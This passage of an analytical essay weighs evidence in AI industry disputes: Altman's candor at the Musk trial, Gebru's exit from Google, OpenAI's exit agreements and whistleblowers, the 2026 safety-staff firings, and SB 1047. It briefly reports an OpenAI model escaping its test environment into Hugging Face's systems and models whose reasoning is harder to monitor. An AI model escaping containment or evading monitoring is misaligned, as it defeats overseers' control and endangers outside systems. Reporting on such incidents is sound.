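Murati made the most specific charge. In recorded testimony, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the company's internal deployment safety board, which reviews models before release. She called his statement false, according to Peters (2026) in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

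Sutskever's memo contained the same charge, but he had heard it from Murati, so the memo is not independent evidence. He had not asked Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported, and he admitted he did not know whether the model went through the review. The charge is consistent with WilmerHale's finding that product safety was not the reason for the firing, because directors can be alarmed that an executive misreported a safety decision without believing the product was dangerous.

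Murati also said that Altman had undermined her and set executives against each other. But Bensinger and Babu (2026) report that she had wanted him to stay, and had pressed the directors for a fuller explanation, because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". By the time of the trial she ran a competing AI company, which gave her a reason to criticize Altman, but her screenshots dated from when she worked for him.

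Toner testified that the directors acted on a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than any single cause. She may not have been neutral. A month before the firing, she published an article that criticized OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever had discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported her leaving. He also testified that the directors talked briefly with Anthropic the weekend after the firing about a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge, and that Toner seemed the most supportive.

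Another former director, Shivon Zilis, said the board had been extremely concerned that OpenAI released ChatGPT without communicating with directors. The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* also notes that she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children.

Altman rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the court (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He said that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI for himself. OpenAI called Musk's lawsuit sour grapes and an attempt to help his own AI company.

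The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, said the case came down to whom the jurors believed. On May 18, 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine-member advisory jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The jurors therefore did not have to say whom they believed. Gonzalez Rogers agreed that the suit came too late and dismissed the case. Musk said he would appeal.

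The jury did not rule on the substance of Musk's claims, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman had been dishonest. A ruling on the substance might not have settled it either. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains that the remaining question was whether OpenAI's founders had misused Musk's donations and broken promises to him. Altman's candor with his directors in 2023 was a separate matter.

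### What 747 signatures could show

Later evidence makes the board look more sincere than it did in 2023, but no more competent. WilmerHale, Toner and Sutskever agree that the directors fired Altman because they had stopped trusting him. His chief scientist and his chief technology officer each said under oath that he had been untruthful. People still dispute whether particular statements were lies or misunderstandings, whether they formed a pattern, and whether they justified firing him. Sutskever, for instance, considered it lying when Altman told two people different things about the company's plans, but others might call that indecision or poor management.

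Twelve former employees publicly turned against Altman in April 2025, criticizing him and OpenAI in a court filing that included the charge that the company's mission had been a "facade". According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI did not respond directly to what they said about Altman, but said that its mission would stay the same and pointed out that some of them now worked at Anthropic. The twelve were far fewer than the 747 employees who had taken Altman's side in November 2023, but they had 17 more months of evidence and no longer worked for him.

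OpenAI's researchers overwhelmingly backed Altman when the board questioned his honesty, though the surveys might lead one to expect a company's researchers to side against its chief executive in such a dispute. Their support was good evidence that they wanted him in charge and thought the board had behaved badly, but poor evidence about his candor. Sutskever and Murati knew the accusations better than almost anyone, and both wanted Altman back without having decided that the accusations were false. Kwon's own account of what he told Altman would be better evidence on the GPT-4 Turbo accusation than all 747 signatures.

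## What a researcher's departure shows: Google in 2020, OpenAI in 2024 and 2026

Researchers who leave an AI company and criticize it usually know things that outsiders don't, and some risk a lot of money by speaking out. But the company can nearly always give another explanation for the departure, and the contracts and emails that would settle the matter are usually secret. In disputes at Google in 2020 and at OpenAI in 2024 and 2026, what outsiders could conclude depended largely on which of those documents they saw.

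### Google and the paper on language models

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's research team on the ethics of AI. In 2020 she, Emily Bender and several colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the harms of large language models. They argued that training ever-larger models used a great deal of energy, that the collections of web text the models learned from were too large to inspect properly, and that readers would mistake fluent sentences for understanding. Google already used a large language model in its search engine.

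In November a Google vice president, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had objected to the paper, and said that if Google didn't meet them, she would work out a date for leaving. She also wrote to an internal mailing list, criticizing how Google treated her and handled diversity. On December 2 Google accepted her resignation, effective immediately, and Kacholia cited the mailing-list message as the reason for not waiting.

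Gebru said that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told the staff that she had resigned. Their accounts agree on most of the facts, including that she offered to leave if Google refused her conditions. They differ on whether an employee has resigned or been fired when she offers to leave later and her employer ends her job at once. "Dismissed" seems the better word, because Google chose the date and cited her conduct as a reason for it. But an outsider can't judge the quality of her paper from whether she resigned or was dismissed.

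Dean spoke about the paper as both a researcher and an executive. He is one of the most respected computer scientists in the industry, and he told the staff that the paper did not meet Google's standard for publication because it ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said the authors had given Google's reviewers one day instead of the required two weeks. Someone who trusted his judgment as a scientist would have concluded that the paper was weak. But Dean was also responsible for a division whose technology the paper criticized, so he had an interest in that conclusion.

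Some of his claims could be checked. Members of Gebru's team replied that nearly half of Google's papers reached the reviewers with a day's notice or less. Independent reviewers accepted the paper for an academic conference, which published it in March 2021. A company may set a higher standard than a conference, but the paper was evidently good enough for the field. Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review of papers on "sensitive topics" in 2020, and in at least three cases had asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. This supports Gebru's side more strongly than anything about her own case, because it comes from other researchers' papers.

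Dean's criticism was stronger on energy. *Stochastic Parrots* repeated an outside estimate of the carbon emissions from one method of designing a model. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), Patterson, Dean and colleagues reported that this estimate was 88 times too high for Google's own equipment. Gebru's critics at the company were right that the figure was misleading, but only Google had the measurements, and it published them months after she left.

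Gebru lost her job, but a year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute with $3.7 million from foundations, so her reputation as a critic also helped her career. However, neither the institute nor any grudge about her treatment can explain the paper, because she wrote it while Google was still paying her.

Nearly 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 people outside the company signed a petition supporting her. The employees were about 2 percent of Google's workforce, whereas 97 percent of OpenAI's staff signed a letter supporting Altman three years later. But the Google employees were criticizing their own employer and had no share sale to protect, so they had less reason to sign unless they agreed with the petition. Most of them, like most of the OpenAI staff, had no firsthand knowledge of the dispute at their company.

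On December 17, nine members of Congress led by Representative Yvette Clarke and Senator Ron Wyden wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking how Gebru came to leave and how the company reviewed its research. In February 2021, Google changed its rules for reviewing papers and handling departures, but it did not publish the findings of its internal inquiry. The same month, it fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had been searching her emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

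### Two farewells and a refusal at OpenAI

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after voting to fire Altman. In his farewell message he praised Altman's leadership and said he was confident that the company would build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) that was "both safe and beneficial." Nothing in the message suggested that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying. He stood by that view of Altman under oath in 2025.

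Jan Leike resigned the same week and was much blunter. He and Sutskever had led the team working on how to control future AI systems more capable than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. As one of the team's leaders, he knew firsthand how much it received. OpenAI had announced in 2023 that it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem his team was working on, but anonymous sources told Fortune that the team never got it. Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, within two weeks. That gave him a reason to make OpenAI look bad, but if his complaint about computing power were false, OpenAI could have refuted it with its own usage records.

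Five senators asked OpenAI in a letter whether it still planned to honor the 20 percent commitment (U.S. Senate, 2024). The company replied that the commitment covered safety work across the whole company, which made it easier to meet than the promise OpenAI had made in 2023.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April, risked more than either of them. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. He refused, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). He estimated that this was about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

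Kokotajlo's refusal is one of the clearest costly signals the AI industry has produced. He acted before any public outcry and had good reason to think the money was gone, so his refusal is strong evidence that he thought he might need to warn people about OpenAI. It is weaker evidence that the company was dangerous, because many colleagues who had seen much of the same information stayed.

### What the documents changed

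On May 17, 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox on OpenAI's exit agreements. They banned criticism of the company for life and barred signers from saying that the agreement existed. Former employees who refused to sign could lose their vested shares.

Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. He acknowledged that the exit papers had included a clause allowing it, and said he was embarrassed that he had not known. Readers then had to choose between people who had left the company and a chief executive who admitted a mistake. People expect executives to deny things, so Altman's admission was persuasive, as the experiments on unexpected messages suggest.

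Piper then obtained the documents, which Vox was the first to publish, according to Whistleblower Network News. The founding papers of the company that held the employees' shares gave OpenAI broad power to take shares back, and Altman had signed those papers in April 2023. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter that explicitly required a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep their shares. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed an agreement that banned criticism.

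These papers made it much harder to believe that OpenAI's leadership as a whole did not know about the terms, since several executives had signed them. The papers did not prove that Altman had lied, because chief executives sign many documents without reading them closely, and they did not contradict his statement that OpenAI had never actually taken anyone's shares. But either he knew the terms included a power that could silence his staff, or he signed them without finding out. In both cases, his assurances about how the company treats people deserve less weight.

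Before the documents came out, anyone who wanted to know whether the threat was real had to judge whether Kokotajlo or Altman was more sincere. Afterward, they could read the threat in the contract, and the motives of the speakers and the leaker no longer mattered to that question. Readers still have to ask whether a leaked document is genuine, whether someone has left out a page that changes its meaning, and whether the company ever used the power it describes. OpenAI removed the doubt about authenticity by apologizing instead of disputing the papers.

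Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the ban on criticism, unless the ban applied to both sides. Kokotajlo kept his equity. Sayidali and colleagues attribute the reversal to media coverage and say the law offered little protection. One of them, Karl Koch, helps AI whistleblowers speak out, so he has an interest in showing that the law is inadequate. The timing does support their account, however.

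### How agreements distort what outsiders hear

Companies have ordinary reasons to make employees keep secrets. A nondisclosure agreement can stop an engineer from taking a new training method to a competitor or publishing an unfixed security flaw. OpenAI's ban on criticism went much further because it also covered opinions. A former employee could have broken it by calling the company careless, without revealing any facts about its products.

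Such a ban makes silence uninformative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a journalist thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a departing safety researcher has serious concerns. Without a ban, a researcher who has them would keep quiet 40 percent of the time, and one who has none would keep quiet 95 percent of the time, so silence should lower the journalist's estimate to about 30 percent. But if a ban makes worried researchers keep quiet 95 percent of the time too, the estimate should stay at 50 percent. A journalist who doesn't know about the ban will lower the estimate by mistake, and OpenAI's agreement barred people who signed it from revealing that it existed.

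Praise also becomes misleading when discontented former employees can't speak freely, because people outside hear mostly from the contented ones. Reporters in May 2024 therefore could not safely read Sutskever's warm farewell as a statement of his views. Nobody has shown that an agreement explains the farewell, and he may simply have wanted to part on good terms.

The critics who do speak tend to be people who can afford to lose the money or are worried enough to accept losing it. A legislator who hears only from them may overestimate how alarmed the typical employee is, even though there is too little criticism overall. It is hard to know which of the two errors is larger.

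Companies can also filter what current employees publish. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of general AI faced a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what it considered appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. This is one person's account, but it resembles what Reuters reported about Google's sensitive-topics review. If both accounts are right, published company research probably looks somewhat more reassuring than the work behind it.

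### The "right to warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen people published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two were from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Six of them, all from OpenAI, signed anonymously. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed it.

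The letter's signers asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that ban criticism over risks, and to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organization. If those channels failed, they wanted employees to be able to go public without retaliation. They also asked for more transparency, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Sayidali and colleagues explain that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they protect people who report lawbreaking, and most of the risks that worried the signers weren't illegal. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

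Platformer complained that the signers called OpenAI reckless without offering many details. The complaint is fair, and the letter should not have made readers much more confident that OpenAI was reckless. But people bound by confidentiality agreements would write a vague letter whether or not they had alarming details to give. The letter was much better evidence for its narrower claim that employees could not speak freely, because the signers were describing their own contracts, and anyone could read one in Vox.

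More specific allegations came in July, when OpenAI whistleblowers disclosed that they had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. Grassley, the Republican senator from Iowa, asked Altman for records of every employee request to disclose information to federal authorities, including whether OpenAI had allowed it. He also raised a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of its GPT-4 Omni model to meet a May release date. A company spokesperson acknowledged that the launch had put its teams under stress but said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" on safety (Press Herald, 2024), a claim that only the testing records could confirm or refute.

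Senator Warren and Representative Trahan also wrote to Altman after the employees' letter. Their footnotes cite The New York Times, Reuters, Ars Technica and CNBC, and the five senators also cited The New York Times. Such letters can force a company to answer, but they are not further evidence for the allegations, because the legislators mostly learned of them from the same news reports as the public.

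### Former insiders at the Senate

On September 17, 2024, four former insiders testified before the Senate subcommittee that had heard Altman in 2023. They were William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the June letter; Helen Toner, one of the directors who had fired Altman; Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had dismissed in 2021; and David Evan Harris, who had worked at Meta.

Saunders made the most useful allegation. He testified that for long periods, he or hundreds of other engineers at OpenAI could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. This was a claim about the company's conduct, which he was in a position to see, and it was precise enough for OpenAI to refute if it was false. He also told the senators that general AI might arrive in as little as three years, but his years at OpenAI gave him much less of an advantage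 in predicting that.

The four had an advantage over the witnesses of 2023 because they knew the companies from the inside and no longer worked for them. But the senators had chosen people known for their criticism, so the four were not representative of former employees.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

In May 2025 Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* with Senators Chris Coons, Marsha Blackburn, Amy Klobuchar, Josh Hawley and Brian Schatz (U.S. Senate, 2025). Blackburn, Klobuchar and Hawley had questioned Altman in May 2023. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, led the House version, as MeriTalk reported.

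The bill would forbid companies to retaliate against employees who report AI security weaknesses or violations. Sayidali and colleagues argue that it is unusual because it would protect employees who reasonably believe there is a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without requiring them to show that the company broke a law. Federal employees already have this kind of protection. California's SB 53, by contrast, protects disclosures about dangers only when the danger meets the law's "catastrophic" threshold. The federal bill would also bar contract terms that force retaliation disputes into private arbitration, where outsiders would not hear of them.

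The bill has support from both parties and from 22 groups that wrote to the chair of the Senate committee responsible for it, according to Sen. Chuck Grassley's office. Yet neither chamber has passed it. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* shows no action in the Senate since the day the bill was introduced, and lists only one of the committee's 23 members as a co-sponsor. The Lobby's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* shows the House version in the same position.

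In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress has to pass, and extended them to contractors. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections. If Congress passes none of these before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again.

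### Three dismissals at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI lost the power to threaten employees' vested shares in 2024, but it could still fire them. Sayidali and colleagues describe how the company dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her departure had nothing to do with her concerns. She denied the accusation. An outsider can't tell from those facts who was right, because the dates fit both accounts.

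The dispute that autumn was larger. On October 1 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and program manager Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) writes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had both helped investigate what became known as the Hugging Face incident. During a cybersecurity test, an OpenAI model had broken out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside research group OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

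OpenAI said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures." A week later, the researchers published a letter to three of the company's safety and advisory bodies. OpenAI repeated its position the next day, saying it had acted after "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). OpenAI told Fortune that there was a pattern of misconduct but did not say what anyone had shared or with whom.

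In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking a story to The Information about new OpenAI models whose reasoning was harder to monitor, and said the story had damaged their own work. Balesni had been trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models that people cannot monitor. He wrote that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. According to the letter, Korbak had followed the rules on outside contacts that applied at the time, while OpenAI was still writing new ones. Korbak wrote separately that talking to METR was his job, and that the company told him, but only orally, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR.

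Wang said OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. According to the letter, she had been given access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. The department didn't, and the executive's messages appeared mixed in with her own. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

The three were dismissed, so their departure isn't evidence of sincerity in the way that choosing to give up a job would be. They also had their reputations to defend. Their account still deserves more weight than OpenAI's general statement, because much of it would be easy to disprove if it were false. OpenAI's records would show if Wang never asked the IT department to remove her access, and the directors could say if none of them knew about Balesni's work. People who invent a story usually avoid details their opponent can check.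 But OpenAI's silence on these details doesn't prove much, because it may have kept quiet to protect itself in a lawsuit or to respect the privacy of former staff.

OpenAI's statement and the letter conflict most directly on the rules. The company says it had "clear policies", while the researchers say that in the Hugging Face investigation "internal policies were being developed in real time." Outsiders could largely settle this by reading the written policy and checking its date, but neither side has published it.

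Other evidence may no longer exist. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, on the encrypted app Signal. Constantin (2026), in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*, also reports that the researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. Many security-minded people use disappearing messages by habit, but someone passing on secrets would probably use them too. Their use makes the company's suspicion easier to understand, and it also means the researchers can't produce the messages to clear themselves.

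Companies have given the same kind of reason before. Google accused Mitchell of taking confidential files. OpenAI fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a planning document with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive, and thezvi stresses in *OpenAI #8* that the details of the dismissal come from Aschenbrenner himself. Safety researchers are especially exposed to such accusations because much of their work involves talking to people outside the company. This makes real violations more likely, and it also gives a company a convenient excuse to fire someone it finds troublesome. Outsiders can't easily tell a real violation from an excuse, because the information that would prove a leak is confidential.

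Many people made up their minds before hearing any of this. On the day the news broke, a campaigner told Common Dreams, in *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026), that Altman was allegedly firing the people hired to keep the public safe. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued that the dismissals exposed the danger of letting AI companies supervise themselves. That conclusion holds even if OpenAI was right about the three, because outsiders had no independent way to check. The word "whistleblowers" is harder to justify, because in their letter the three describe doing their jobs and don't claim to have reported any wrongdoing.

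They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to end its work with METR or give outside auditors less access. So far it has done neither. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements for METR and three other organizations to work inside the company. They also feared that colleagues would stop speaking up, which outsiders can hardly check.

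### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned the week the dismissals became public and explained why in The Atlantic. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, quotes him as writing that his former colleagues "try to make good choices", but that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking the care he thought necessary. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

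Robinson's restraint makes his criticism more credible. He praised the staff and accused nobody of lying. Unlike the three researchers, he left by choice, though he has not said publicly what he gave up by leaving. His central example, OpenAI's failure to contain its models during testing, was already public, so readers didn't need to trust him on it. He added the judgment that the failure came from the company's normal way of working. A member of the safety team is well placed to judge that. But a company of OpenAI's size will always have some employees who think it moves too fast, and one resignation can't show how many employees share his view.

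OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It added that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Most of these measures are improvements, so they are compatible with Robinson's criticism. That week, OpenAI also shelved the launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had failed the company's own safety tests. This is better evidence in OpenAI's favor, since a company that cared only about its launch dates would not have shelved the model.

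### What twenty House Democrats asked

Representative Greg Casar of Texas had been writing to OpenAI about its security incidents since August. OpenAI answered his first letter on August 31. Two days later, Casar (2026) called the response "insufficient" because the company had not released the logs of its models' actions that he had asked for.

On October 29 Casar and nineteen other House Democrats wrote again. They asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep a pause on OpenAI's most capable models in place until there was independent oversight. According to their letter, the company had paused training, testing and tool use for those models. In 11 sets of questions, the lawmakers also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to fire them, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or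 talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

They also made an allegation in the letter that may matter more than the dismissals. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to be quick to keep the models' release on schedule. OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings in its August answer to Casar.

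OpenAI has given this allegation some indirect support. In late October the company said that when it replayed the Hugging Face incident, its new monitors raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the breach. Engineers who build a monitor after an incident know what to look for, so this test may overstate how well the new monitors work. But it suggests that better monitoring could have prevented the breach, as the two employees' warning implied. If they gave that warning in emails or messages, those records would show whether executives answered as The New York Times reported.

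The two employees would also have had a better claim to protection under Grassley's bill than the three OpenAI dismissed. They told their own managers about a danger, and the bill covers internal reports as well as reports to the federal government. METR and Redwood Research are private organizations, so the bill probably wouldn't cover a conversation with either of them.

The lawmakers gave OpenAI until November 13 to answer. As of early December, neither the company nor the lawmakers appear to have published a reply, though OpenAI may have answered privately. The lawmakers could not compel an answer because they wrote as individual members of the House minority, without a committee's power to issue a subpoena.

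## California's SB 1047: a governor chooses between divided experts

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made the largest AI developers publish safety plans, undergo audits and report dangerous incidents to the state. Leading AI scientists and companies campaigned on both sides, and Governor Gavin Newsom had about a month to decide whether to sign it.

### What the bill required

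State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. It also covered models made by retraining one of these at a cost of over $10 million. In August 2024 The American Prospect reported that $100 million was more than the estimated cost of any known model.

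The bill dealt only with "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or crimes that a model committed with little human supervision. Other harms of similar gravity counted too.

Under the bill, before training a covered model, a developer would have to secure it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and publish a safety plan with trade secrets removed. Before release, it would have to test whether the model could cause critical harm, and it could not release the model if the risk was unreasonable. An outside auditor would check compliance every year from 2026. A senior executive would also sign a yearly compliance statement. Developers would have 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state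 attorney general.

The attorney general could sue companies that broke these rules. If a violation caused injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could be up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, a first fine could reach $20 million.

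The whistleblower rules would have barred companies from using contracts like OpenAI's exit agreements to keep employees from warning the state. Employees could have reported a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm even if the company had broken no law. Contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks would have had the same protection.

### Who supported and opposed it

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell wrote to California's leaders in support of the bill, which they considered the bare minimum for effective regulation. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose image database helped start the current era of AI, argued in Fortune that it would hurt open-source developers and university research. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, objected that it regulated a general-purpose technology instead of its harmful uses. Yann LeCun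 also opposed it and thought its concern with catastrophe was misguided.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic asked for changes, and legislators made many of them, including dropping a proposed new state agency. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", which The American Prospect described as just short of an endorsement. Elon Musk, who ran the AI company xAI, endorsed the bill.

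On September 9, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter asking Newsom to approve the bill, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Those still at OpenAI, Google or Meta were contradicting their employer, which is some evidence that they were sincere. But the signers were a small fraction of the companies' staff, and employees who opposed the bill had little reason to write a letter when their companies were already lobbying against it. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of what company researchers as a whole thought.

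Almost everyone in the debate had an interest that the other side could point to:

| Speaker | Position | Interest at stake |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google, Meta | Against | Avoiding audits, fines and lawsuits |
| Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator (investors) | Against | Investments in OpenAI and in AI startups |
| LeCun | Against | Job at Meta |
| Li | Against | Her own AI startup, with money from Andreessen Horowitz |
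| Ng | Against | A fund that starts AI companies |
| Anthropic | Cautiously in favor | A reputation for safety, and rules it had helped to shape |
| Musk | In favor | Rivalry with OpenAI |
| Center for AI Safety | In favor, as co-sponsor | Its director's stake in a company that tests AI for safety |

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, had helped write the bill and also advised xAI. When critics said that mandatory audits would bring customers to his testing company, he gave up his shares in it and challenged the investors opposing the bill to do the same. Giving up a possible profit made his support for the bill more credible, though outsiders could not know what shares in such a young company would have been worth.

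Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, also opposed it. The American Prospect calculated that three of the eight had received about $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, AI investors and software companies whose trade groups opposed the bill, including donations from employees. It also reported that Pelosi's household owned at least $16 million in shares and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The article was sympathetic to the bill, and the donations are weak evidence of influence, since the three represented Silicon Valley and would have heard from its companies anyway.

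A rule of trusting researchers and distrusting executives would have been hard to apply here, because the most famous scientists disagreed with one another, and so did the companies. Li and Ng were scientists who had also founded businesses. Apart from LeCun, the best-known scientists who opposed the bill had money in AI startups, while its best-known scientific supporters mostly did not. Their financial interest is a reason to give the opponents' forecasts about startups somewhat less weight, but people who build companies may also know more about what would harm startups.

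### What they disagreed about

Some of the dispute was about what the bill said. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) separates honest differences over how to regulate technology from possible misstatements of the text. Anyone could check the possible misstatements by reading the bill, and Turing Award winners had no special authority on them. For example, critics said open-source developers could not comply because they cannot shut down copies of a model that other people have downloaded. But the final text required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled.

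The critics had a better argument about liability. The bill would also have required a developer to take reasonable care that modified versions of its model did not create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot stop a stranger from removing its safeguards, so it might have decided not to publish. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a list of opponents from the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, quotes an alliance of AI organizations calling the requirements "technically infeasible". Lawyers are better placed than AI researchers to judge whether courts would have read "reasonable care" so strictly.

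The two sides also disagreed about forecasts. Supporters expected models to be able to help with biological or cyber attacks within a few years, while LeCun and others did not. Opponents predicted that companies would leave California. Researchers at leading AI companies told The American Prospect that this was nonsense, and moving would not have helped companies much because the bill applied to anyone doing business in the state.

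People who agreed on every fact and forecast could still have disagreed about the bill if they differed on how much innovation to give up for a lower chance of disaster, or on whether a developer or the person who misuses its model should be held responsible for the damage. *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill premature and said it would duplicate federal work. Calling the bill premature combines a forecast about when the danger will arrive with a judgment about how long it is acceptable to wait.

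### Three polls and their wording

Both sides also told Newsom that the public agreed with them. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favors regulation, questioned 1,000 Californians on July 9 for its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). A month later the California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll of 1,005 likely voters. Rosenblatt (2024) reported in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* that more of them opposed the bill than supported it. AIPI then wrote a new questionnaire with Dean Ball, a policy researcher who was skeptical of regulating AI. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* gives the answers of 1,018 likely voters surveyed on September 13–14.

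| Poll | How the question described the bill | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | Safety tests, and liability for catastrophic harm if companies "did not take appropriate precautions" | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | A new state agency, and fines for "small startup companies" that disobey "state bureaucrats" | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI and Ball, September | Safety protocols, audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general | 62% | 25% |

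The August question included only the argument against the bill, that it might drive companies and jobs away. Respondents had just read that AI could bring California up to 11 million new jobs in five years. The question was also misleading because a small startup could not have afforded to train a model that the bill covered. AIPI's July question included arguments from both sides but left out the audits and the state board, which some people might have disliked.

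The September poll is the best of the three because a supporter and a critic agreed on the wording. It mentioned the audits, the board and the lawsuits, and support was still more than twice as high as opposition. But many people probably had no firm opinion before a pollster described the bill. In July, 59 percent supported the bill after reading the arguments, but only 47 percent said their representatives should vote for it, and 38 percent were not sure.

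AIPI and Ball also asked people to choose a side after telling them who was on each. Hinton, Bengio and Musk were among the supporters, and Pelosi, startups and investors were among the critics. People sided with the supporters by 48 percent to 33, a smaller lead than when they chose between the two sides' arguments (54 to 28). Famous scientists' names did not visibly help the bill, but this was not an experiment that could isolate their effect, because the same people answered both questions and the list mixed scientists with politicians. The list also left out Li, Ng and LeCun, so the poll could not show how people choose between eminent scientists who disagree.

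### Newsom's reasons for the veto

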